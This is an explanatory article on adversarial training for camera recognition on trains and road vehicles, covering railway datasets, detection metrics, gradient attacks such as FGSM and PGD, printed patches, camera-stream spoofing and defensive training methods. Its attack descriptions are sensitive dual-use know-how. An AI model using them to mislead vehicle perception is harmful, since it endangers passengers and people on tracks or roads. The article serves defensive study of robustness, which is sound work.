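# Adversarial training for camera-based recognition in rail and road transport

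## Camera recognition on trains and road vehicles, and how it fails

Adversarial training is a method for making image-recognition models harder to mislead. Developers alter pictures, within a stated limit, until a model gets them wrong. They then train the model on these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, with the correct labels. The method differs from training generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images.

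Trains and road vehicles both use recognition models to interpret camera images, and a mistake by these models can injure people. Researchers have tried adversarial training mostly on road images, with little work on railway images, and results from one domain may not hold in the other.

### What the camera has to recognise

On the road, a camera system has to find and read signs and traffic lights, and detect pedestrians and other vehicles. On the railway, it has to identify the train's own track, which near a station may be one of many running side by side. It also has to find signals, read their aspects (what a signal currently shows, such as stop or proceed), and detect people or objects on the line. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, also include vegetation that grows into the space a train needs to pass.

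Engineers use different kinds of model for these tasks. A classifier gives a whole picture one label, such as "red" for a close-up of a signal. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, for instance a person at a level crossing. A segmentation model maps the scene by labelling every pixel, for instance as rail or grass. A classifier can only choose the wrong label, while a detector can also miss an object, report one that does not exist, or put the box in the wrong place.

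A train's recognition system must detect an object and also locate it relative to the track, because that position determines whether the object matters. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts passengers on a platform, who are ordinary background, with pedestrians who step onto the tracks. A detector may draw a perfect box around the person in both cases, but the train should brake only for someone on the tracks.

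### Where camera recognition on trains stands in 2026

Metros have run without drivers since the 1970s, mostly on lines closed off from their surroundings. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (Mcmurray, 2026) lists cities in Europe, Asia, Canada, Australia and South America with unattended trains, while almost every US transit system still needs an operator on board. As Bätz and colleagues explain, restricted access and platform doors let the control system assume a clear track. The safety record of closed metros, however good, is therefore weak evidence about how safely trains can rely on cameras.

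Automation is at an earlier stage on ordinary railways, which have level crossings and open platforms. The industry classifies it by Grade of Automation (GoA). At GoA2, a computer accelerates and brakes while a driver in the cab watches the line. At GoA4, the train needs no staff on board. Higgins (2026), in *Siemens delivers first Nordic ATO over ETCS mainline trial in Finland*, describes a GoA2 trial on 19 kilometres of main line at up to 100 km/h, which relied on the European Train Control System (ETCS) to supervise the train's movement.

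In Germany, a Siemens train drove itself from a siding to a platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre at no more than 40 km/h, according to *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from the rail digitalisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland. The train's sensors monitored the track, and it could sound its horn or brake for an obstacle. A second train, from the Stuttgart suburban network, carried a Bosch detection system in shadow mode, meaning that the system ran during real journeys but had no control over the train. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain* adds that the conversion did not affect the train's existing authorisation for service, so the tests could use the national network.

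In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the head of the company's rail infrastructure business calls fully automated driving in open rail systems feasible. The same statement describes the project as groundwork for later standards and approval. The demonstration supports the feasibility claim for depot moves at 40 km/h, but it provides little evidence about express trains, as the next calculation shows.

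In that project, ETCS gave permission to move, so no camera had to read a signal. Railvolution's *ARTE Project continues* describes two regional diesel trains in Lower Saxony that use cameras to look for obstacles and image recognition to read the existing lineside signals, in place of ETCS trackside equipment. Misreading a signal matters far more on these trains. DLR's *RemODtrAIn project launch* describes another project, on remote-controlled trains in depots, with vehicle tests planned for 2028 and a planned trial of obstacle detection in daily operation on the Berlin S-Bahn. Bosch Engineering's entry in the AutomatedTrain handbook lists driver assistance systems and low-speed automation as the early products, with higher speeds to follow.

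### Braking distance and pixels

A vehicle travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. A train at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) that slows at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,410 metres, while a car at 100 km/h that slows at 7 m/s² needs about 55 metres. These illustrative figures leave out reaction time, and each second of delay adds another 44 metres to the train's stopping distance.

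In a simple camera model, an object of width W at distance Z spans f × W / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 5,000, a person 0.5 metres wide spans 2.5 pixels at 1,000 metres. The table gives results for the same assumed camera at the distance where each vehicle would have to start braking.

| Illustrative case | Deceleration | Braking distance | Width of a 0.5 m person at that distance |
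|---|---|---|---|
| Train at 160 km/h | 0.7 m/s² | about 1,410 m | 1.8 pixels |
| Train at 40 km/h | 0.7 m/s² | about 88 m | 28 pixels |
| Car at 100 km/h | 7 m/s² | about 55 m | 45 pixels |

Recognition for a depot train at 40 km/h is thus roughly the same problem as for a car. It is a different problem for the fast train, which also cannot steer around obstacles. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, note that train braking distances exceed the range of common obstacle sensors such as lidar (laser ranging) and stereo cameras. They propose a camera with a long zoom lens on a movable mount. In the example above, a focal length five times as long would turn 2.5 pixels into 12.5, but the view would be much narrower, so the system would have to aim the camera correctly.

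Railways have one advantage for camera recognition, which is that rails and sleepers look much the same for kilometres and the train can only go where the track goes. Brucker and colleagues use this regularity to train a model to recognise normal track from small patches of the image. Anything on the track that does not look like track counts as a possible obstacle. An ordinary detector works from a fixed list of classes, which will never contain everything that can fall onto a railway line.

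### How the scores work

Most scores for detectors and segmentation models are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. A detection usually counts as correct only if its IoU is above some threshold, often 0.5.

This rule penalizes small objects more heavily for the same position error. A box 45 pixels wide that sits one pixel too far to the side still has an IoU of about 0.96. For a box 2.5 pixels wide, the same error lowers the IoU to 0.43, and the score counts a person the model detected as both a miss and a false alarm.

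A detector also assigns a confidence to each box. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold lets in more boxes, which can raise recall but never lower it, and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over all object classes. Many researchers also average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards exact placement, while AP@50 uses only the 0.50 threshold. Because mAP combines precision and recall, a score of 40 out of 100 does not mean that the detector finds 40% of the objects.

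The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which averages the pixel-level IoU across classes. Rare classes count as much as common ones, but an error confined to a small and dangerous area, such as the strip between the rails, can still have little effect on the score.

### Public railway images and the starting level

Road researchers have for years had large shared image collections with common tests, such as KITTI, Waymo and nuScenes. The railway collections are smaller or narrower. RailSem19, which most railway studies use, has 8,500 images from 530 video sequences, all from the driver's viewpoint. Every pixel is labelled, but boxes around individual objects are sparse. OSDaR23 combines data from colour and infrared cameras, lidar and radar, and includes staged dangerous scenes, but its 45 sequences contain only about 154 seconds of recording and 426 metres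 of travel. Its successor, OSDaR26, has about 29 minutes of recording.

FRSign is a dataset of French railway signals with 105,352 images, many of them near-duplicates, and GERALD is a dataset of German signals with 5,000. RailGoerl24 contains staged scenes of people and bicycles in danger, all recorded at one location. Real images of unexpected objects on the track are the scarcest. Brucker and colleagues had to make their 7,142 test images by pasting objects from another dataset into RailSem19 images, and a model may react to traces of the pasting as well as to the objects.

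RAIL-BENCH, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, is the first attempt at a common test. It has 2,500 images for objects and rails, with 500 held back for testing, and another 740 for vegetation. The training and test images for objects and rails come from different places. Its baselines are the reference point for measuring any gain or loss from adversarial training on open railway data.

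The best detector that Bätz and colleagues tried was DINO-DETR, already trained on everyday photographs (the COCO collection) and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on railway images. It reached an mAP of 39.6 on easy objects, 30.4 on moderate ones and 20.8 on the full set. Its AP@50 results were uneven across classes.

| Class | Everyday photographs only | After railway fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
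| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Catenary pole (carries the overhead wire) | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Signal pole | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |

The signal figure of 35.1 is low, and it measures only whether the model finds a light signal. RAIL-BENCH has a single class for signals, so the model could score just as well without telling red from green.

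An "easy" object has a box with an area of at least 50 × 50 pixels and is less than a quarter hidden, while a "moderate" one has at least 30 × 30 pixels and is less than three quarters hidden. With the illustrative camera described above, a person 0.5 metres wide and 1.75 metres tall meets the easy size threshold up to about 94 metres away and the moderate one up to about 156 metres. Beyond that, the person appears only in the hard category, mixed with everything else. The two better scores, for easy and moderate objects, therefore don't measure how well the system detects a person a kilometre ahead.

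Two scores measure how well models detect the track. LineAP checks the position and direction of short segments of each rail, while ChamferAP counts each whole rail as either correct or incorrect. A fine-tuned model called YOLinO reached 59.2 on LineAP and 21.5 on ChamferAP. The best ChamferAP result was 35.4, from a model called CLRNet. The models therefore find many pieces of rail in the right place but often fail to join them correctly, and a train needs the joined rails to identify its own track.

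These scores are for public models, not manufacturers' products. DINO-DETR is a general-purpose detector, fine-tuned on 1,500 railway images. YOLinO and CLRNet were developed to detect lines and lanes in road driving. YOLinO was trained first on RailSem19 and then on the same 1,500 images, while the CLRNet version that scored 35.4 was trained on those 1,500 alone. All three models work from single camera images, whereas the AutomatedTrain vehicles combine several kinds of sensor with a digital map. The scores do show that public railway models make many mistakes even without an attack.

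### Three sources of error

**Natural corruption** is unintended degradation of the image, such as from rain, fog, blur or sensor noise. Tiedemann (2025), in *AI-based Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Train Control using Image Recognition*, encountered it in a field test of a camera system for a small autonomous rail vehicle. Vibration degraded the image, the system missed detections, and its overall score for the scene fell to about 20. This is a single example from a bachelor's thesis, without a failure rate, but vibration is a very ordinary cause.

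**Distribution shift** is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use, and it can occur even when the images are sharp. In the table above, DINO-DETR had already been trained to detect people in everyday photographs, yet training on railway images raised its score for people from 54.5 to 71.2. Bätz and colleagues attribute such gains to the visual difference between standard datasets and railway scenes. In their vegetation test, a segmentation model trained on RailSem19 scored an IoU of 0.1 out of 100 for low plants between the rails, while the same model trained on RAIL-BENCH scored 39.9. Part of that gap comes from labelling, since RailSem19 does not mark plants on the track as vegetation, but a train using the RailSem19 model would still fail to identify them.

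Corruption and shift can overlap. Fog degrades a picture, and it is also a shift if the training set contained only clear days. A test for corruption compares the same scene with and without the degradation, while a test for shift compares one collection of scenes with another.

In a **deliberate perturbation**, unlike rain or other natural interference, an attacker computes the change that does the most damage to recognition. The change can cover the whole picture or take the form of a printed patch in one part of the scene. Because the attacker searches for the model's weak points, a model that copes with heavy random noise can still fail under a change that a person would not notice. Tests must limit the size of the change, because a large enough one, such as painting over the lens, would defeat any camera. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget, ε. A budget of 4/255 lets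 every pixel change by at most 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is measured on images altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. The measure is normally mAP for detectors and mIoU for segmentation models. Robust accuracy cannot be interpreted without the name of the attack and the budget, because a weak attack makes any model look strong.

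Attack success rate is the share of attacked images or video frames in which the attack achieves its aim. It is not simply 100% minus robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier reads 90 of 100 signal pictures correctly, and an attack on all 100 leaves 45 correct. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 45%. If the attacker wanted any wrong answer and counts only the 90 pictures that the classifier read correctly before the attack, the success rate is 50%. If the attacker in the same experiment wanted red signals to be read as green, and this happened in 3 of the 30 red pictures, the success rate is 10% of the red pictures.

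## How misleading images are computed

A very simple model shows why a calculated change can defeat recognition when random noise of the same size seldom does.

### A linear score

Suppose a model gives each image the score w·x + b, where x is the list of brightness values on a scale from 0 to 1, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The model multiplies each brightness value by its weight, adds up the results, and adds b. A positive score means "person on the track" and a negative score means "clear track".

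To lower the score, an attacker who may change each input by at most ε subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score, and the total drop is ε times the sum of |w|.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.001, the sum of |w| is about 150.5, and a budget of ε = 2/255 lets an attacker shift the score by up to 1.18. That is enough to lower a score of +1 to −0.18, so the model no longer detects the person. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would be ε × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.003, nearly 400 times smaller.

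*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets out this argument and tests it on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. That budget is about 32 times 2/255. The digit images have only 784 inputs, so each input has to change more to mislead the model.

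Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they too behave in a largely linear way. Later evidence counts against this as a full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behaved less linearly when a picture was changed in the direction of an attack than when it was changed in a random direction. The linear example still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Outline of Deception* that no explanation for the vulnerability of deep networks is widely accepted yet.

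### Ways to measure the size of a change

Researchers measure a perturbation with a norm, a rule for turning many changes into one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and a budget such as 4/255 normally refers to this norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the picture stays nearly the same. The L0 norm is the number of input values that changed, however large each change is.

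The choice matters because very different changes to a picture can shift the score by the same amount. In the linear example, an attacker could repaint only a square of 28 × 28 pixels in black or white. If those pixels were mid-grey before, each of the 2,352 inputs moves by 0.5, and the score again shifts by about 1.18. The square covers 1.6% of the picture and is plainly visible, whereas a change of 2/255 everywhere is not. A robustness result for one of these budgets therefore does not carry over to the other.

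### Three attacks that follow the gradient

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so an attacker cannot work out from the weights alone how best to change each pixel. The usual attacks use the loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a model with weights θ gives a wrong answer for picture x with correct label y. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes, and the software that trains a network can also compute this gradient.

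**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, not its size, so nearly every input value moves by the full budget. This is the worst possible change for the linear model above, but only an approximation of it for a deep network, because the gradient may change between the original picture and the altered one.

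**The basic iterative method (BIM)** takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The step size α is smaller than ε. The clip function moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid brightness range, to the nearest permitted value. For example, take a pixel with brightness 100 on the 255-step scale, a budget ε of 4 and a step size α of 1. FGSM moves it straight to 96 or 104. BIM might move it to 101, then 102, then back to 101 because changes elsewhere in the picture have reversed its gradient, but it can never move it below 96 or above 104. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) proposed BIM and used 20 steps for a budget of 16/255.

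**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** has the same structure but a more general rule for staying inside the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), starting from a random point within the budget

The projection Π replaces the picture with the nearest one the budget allows. With an L∞ budget this is the same as clipping, so the manual for the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) treats BIM as PGD without the random start. Researchers often run PGD from several starting points and keep the most harmful result, because a single run can stall at a picture that is only slightly harmful.

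In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points on individual pictures from a collection of handwritten digits and a collection of small photographs. The runs ended at different altered pictures, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. They also acknowledged that a few altered pictures with much higher losses could exist where gradient methods rarely find them, so withstanding PGD is strong evidence that a model is robust but does not prove it.

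PGD remains the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Developers also commonly use it to generate the images for adversarial training.

These formulas describe untargeted attacks, which are meant to cause any wrong answer. A targeted attack is meant to cause a particular one, such as "green" for a red signal, by lowering the loss for that label. Targeted attacks are usually harder, but one targeted error can matter more than many untargeted ones.

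### From the file to the camera

To test whether such changes still mislead a classifier in photographs, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor light, and gave the photographs to the classifier. Each row of the table comes from a different random sample of 102 everyday pictures, altered with a budget of 16/255.

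| Attack | Correct on original files | Correct on altered files | Correct on photos of original prints | Correct on photos of altered prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| BIM | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Iterative attack aimed at the least likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The iterative attack that was nearly perfect on image files lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finer adjustments, which printing and photography tend to destroy. The coarser changes made by FGSM survived well. An attack's strength on files is therefore a poor guide to its strength in front of a camera. The setup also favoured the attacker because the altered print filled the whole picture that the classifier received, whereas an attacker cannot print over the sky, ballast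 and trees in front of a train.

### What changes when the target is a detector

Unlike a classifier, a detector evaluates many candidate boxes in each picture. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical detector's loss into three parts. The classification loss measures errors in the label, the localisation loss measures errors in the position and size of the box, and the objectness loss measures errors in deciding whether a box contains anything. An attacker can target one or more of these losses to cause any of the detector errors described earlier. Vanishing attacks make the detector miss objects, mislabelling attacks make it misclassify them, and fabrication attacks make it detect objects that aren't there. Invented objects could make a train brake unnecessarily, while an attack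 that shifts boxes could make a person on the track appear to stand beside it.

Some fabrication attacks interfere with non-maximum suppression, the step in which the detector deletes duplicate boxes around the same object. One attack that Winter and colleagues describe shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so the detector keeps them all. Another creates so many false objects that the detector slows down. This delay lengthens a train's stopping distance even if the final result is correct.

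Hiding an object from a detector is generally harder than fooling a classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that the attacker has to suppress several boxes of different sizes that the detector places around the same object. If even one box keeps a high enough confidence score, the detector still reports the object.

### Patches and changing views

An adversarial patch is a visible change confined to one small area of an image. The attacker may use any colours within that area, and the patch can then be printed. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a patch over many background pictures, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When they placed the patch next to the banana as a printed sticker, the classifier labelled the image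 a toaster with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues expected a patch to do less harm to a detector than to a classifier, because the detector would report a toaster where the patch was but still find the other objects. However, Winter and colleagues list later patches that hide people or vehicles from detectors, and one design that works without touching the object it affects.

A printed pattern has to work from more than one viewpoint. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a method called expectation over transformation. At each step, the computer simulates a batch of views with different distances, angles and lighting, then changes the pattern in the direction that best misleads the classifier on average. The researchers used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, a classifier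 called it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong answer 16 times and recognised a turtle twice. A 3D-printed baseball was less successful, with 59 photographs classified as the intended "espresso" and 10 as a baseball. The researchers also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger, more visible change.

Even with this method, a patch works only from some positions. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to objects in seven real scenes and photographed them from measured positions. The patches produced the attacker's chosen label in 45% of the photographs. The rate was 63% from less than a metre away and nearly straight on, and 25% from beyond three metres. When the camera was more than 45 degrees off to the side, the rate was 0.2% at close range but 67% at one to three metres.

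Yuan and Zhang then compared these photographs with a shortcut, pasting a digitally distorted patch onto a picture. For the close, steep views, the success rate was 0.2% in the photographs but 60% with pasted patches. Beyond three metres, the pasted patches gave a rate that was too low. Researchers in this field often use pasted patches because they require no printing or travel, but the results can be too high or too low.

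The same researchers also simulated patches on road signs in 28 reconstructed driving scenes. The effect faded faster than around single objects, and unevenly, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. A railway camera would be even further from the patch. With the illustrative camera from the braking example, a patch as wide as a person would cover too few pixels to show a pattern at the distance where the fast train has to start braking, but it would cover enough at the depot train's braking distance. By this arithmetic, patches are a more plausible threat to slow trains and road vehicles than to long-range obstacle detection. However, a train always approaches a given point along the same line, so a patch there would have to work from fewer angles than one beside a road.

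### Attacks without access to the model

The gradient methods are white-box attacks because they need the model's weights. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including any defences, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge of it. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know, for example, the type of network but not its weights.

A black-box attacker can compute an adversarial example on a substitute model and use it against the real one. This method, called transfer, often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Using several substitutes at once makes success more likely. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones, probably because the extra steps fit the example too closely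 to the substitute.

An attack computed on one detector fools some other detectors but not all. Winter and colleagues found that recent whole-image attacks largely failed to carry over to detectors such as DINO, which are built on transformers, a newer type of network. The best detector in the RAIL-BENCH railway tests belongs to this family. The finding is encouraging for a system whose design stays secret, but it does not show that the detector would withstand an attack computed on its own weights.

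The other route is **queries**, in which the attacker submits many slightly different pictures to the model and studies its outputs. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how those scores change. Measuring the effect of each input value separately would take more than 150,000 queries to estimate one gradient for a 224 × 224 picture, so practical methods change many values at once. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes. Both versions require access to the model's outputs, which a bystander cannot get from a passing train, so an attacker would need the recognition unit itself or a copy of its software.

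### What someone beside the track or road could do

An attacker needs both knowledge of the model and a way to get the altered image into the system.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to change | Possible from beside the track or road? |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | The image data between the camera and the model | No, it requires access to the vehicle's electronics |
| Printed patch | A surface in the camera's view | Yes, but it works only from some distances and angles |
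| Light or reflections | The lighting on an object in view | Yes, under suitable light and with the right equipment |

Road researchers have demonstrated all three. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, and another in which marks that looked like dirt on the road misled a lane-keeping system. Ji and colleagues point out three practical drawbacks for the attacker: a physical change has to be larger than a digital one to still work when seen through a camera, a patch remains visible, so people may notice it, and light-based methods need costly equipment and favourable conditions.

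An attacker can also gain access to the image data. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) presents a tool that inserts false images, or parts of images, into the video stream between a car's camera and its driver-assistance computer. Someone with that much control could show the computer an empty track and would have no reason to limit the change to 2/255 per pixel. Adversarial training cannot solve this problem, because the false image may be an ordinary one. The relevant defence is to protect the vehicle's network.

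Attacks that change every pixel slightly are the least realistic of the three for a bystander to carry out, but researchers use them most. A computer can generate them from just a picture, its label and the model, without simulating printers, viewpoints or sunlight, so it can produce a new attack for each picture at every stage of training.

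## How adversarial training works and what it costs

In adversarial training, developers attack the model afresh on every batch of training pictures and then use the altered pictures to update its weights.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any permitted change could cause:

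min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to picture x, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε is the L∞ budget described earlier, and E is the average over all pictures and their labels y. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents the training. Min-max problems of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

The formula covers every attack within the budget, whatever its method. If the inner maximum for a picture is low enough, no permitted change can make the model misclassify it. But computing that maximum exactly takes too long for a large deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated gradient attack described earlier, and lose the guarantee.

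### One training step

1. Take a batch of pictures, for example 128, with their correct labels.
2. Shift each input value by a random amount within the budget.
3. Run k steps of PGD on each picture while keeping the weights fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the altered pictures with the original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
5. Move on to the next batch, and repeat until training ends.

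The developers have to compute new altered pictures each time, because every update changes the weights that the attack exploited.

Step 4 treats the altered pictures as fixed, even though changing the weights changes which pictures are the worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not meet these conditions, but in their experiments the loss on altered pictures still fell steadily.

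A test of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps in training. The network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step FGSM attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Testing it only with the seven-step attack used in training would have overstated its robustness by about four percentage points.

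### The extra computation

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. Each attack step needs another forward and backward pass, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation. With ten steps, one run through the 1,500 training images in RAIL-BENCH requires as many passes as eleven ordinary runs.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured how long training took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

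| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" training | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single-step training | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Seven-step PGD training | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

The times per epoch are close to the expected ratio of 1 to 2 to 8. "Free" training computes the gradients for the picture and the weights in the same backward pass, so an epoch takes no longer than an ordinary one. But it needed eight times as many epochs as seven-step training, so it saved almost no time overall.

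Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary model of the same size, so it does not delay braking.

### A case with an exact answer

For the linear score w·x + b from the person-on-the-track example, developers can compute the inner maximum without a search. The label y is +1 for "person on the track" and −1 for "clear track". The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. Logistic regression, a standard way to train such a model, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)), which falls as the margin rises.

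As shown earlier, an attack can lower the margin by at most ε times the sum of |w|, so the highest possible loss is

log(1 + exp(−[y(w·x + b) − ε · Σ|w|]))

In the earlier example, the attack lowered the score of +1 by 1.18, which raised the loss from 0.31 to 0.79. Adversarial training lowers this worst-case loss by increasing the margin or reducing the total size of the weights.

The formula also determines which inputs the model should use. Suppose an input's average value is η when the label is +1 and −η when it is −1. A positive weight w on this input adds w × η to the average margin, but the attack removes w × ε. If ε is larger than η, the model does better without the input, even though it carries information about the label.

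This penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of Σ|w| to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty in adversarial training is inside the loss function, so it has little effect once the model is confident, whereas weight decay still applies in full. With a margin of 10, for instance, subtracting 1.18 raises the loss only from about 0.00005 to 0.00015. On handwritten digits, a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 in the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training images, whereas adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

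### Mixing clean and altered pictures

Developers can also train on clean and altered pictures together. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on the clean picture and the loss on its FGSM version. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, this reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Random changes of the same size gave far less protection. A network trained on pictures in which every pixel's value was randomly raised or lowered by 0.25 still had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM. However, FGSM is a weak test, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM pictures with a large budget had no robustness to PGD.

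Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) developed a variant called TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It lets developers choose how much weight to give robustness. TRADES splits the errors under attack into two groups. Natural errors are mistakes the classifier makes even on the clean picture. Boundary errors are mistakes it makes only when the picture is attacked. In the earlier example of 100 signal pictures, the classifier read 90 correctly before the attack and 45 after it, so it made 10 natural errors and 45 boundary errors.

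The TRADES loss has one term for each group:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the model's output for picture x. The left-hand term is low when the model labels the clean picture correctly. The right-hand term is low when the clean and altered pictures produce similar outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. A higher 1/λ gives more weight to the right-hand term. Zhang and colleagues tested ten values of 1/λ on CIFAR-10 with a small network, a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a twenty-step attack. The table gives four of them.

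| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only one point and reduced clean accuracy by two. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy hardly changed over the whole range. A developer needs to measure this trade-off on the actual task, since a setting that works well for one set of pictures may work poorly for another.

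### Single-step training and its collapse

Replacing PGD with one FGSM step reduces the number of passes from k + 1 to two. Researchers had long considered FGSM training useless against stronger attacks, but Wong and colleagues found that it could work if each attack started from a random point within the perturbation budget. They tested every model on CIFAR-10 with fifty-step PGD, using ten restarts and a budget of 8/255.

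| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Single step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Single step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Single step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues call the failure in two of these rows catastrophic overfitting. During training, robust accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training pictures. Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, and the model with the highest clean accuracy in the table has no robustness. Developers can detect the collapse by regularly running PGD on a small batch during training, and then return to an earlier version of the model.

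Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because the model trains on a wider variety of changes. Without a random start, FGSM moves nearly every input by exactly ε, so the model never trains on smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different explanation, that a random start makes the total change smaller on average, and a single gradient step predicts the effect of a small change better than that of a large one. This explanation also fits the collapse at larger step sizes.

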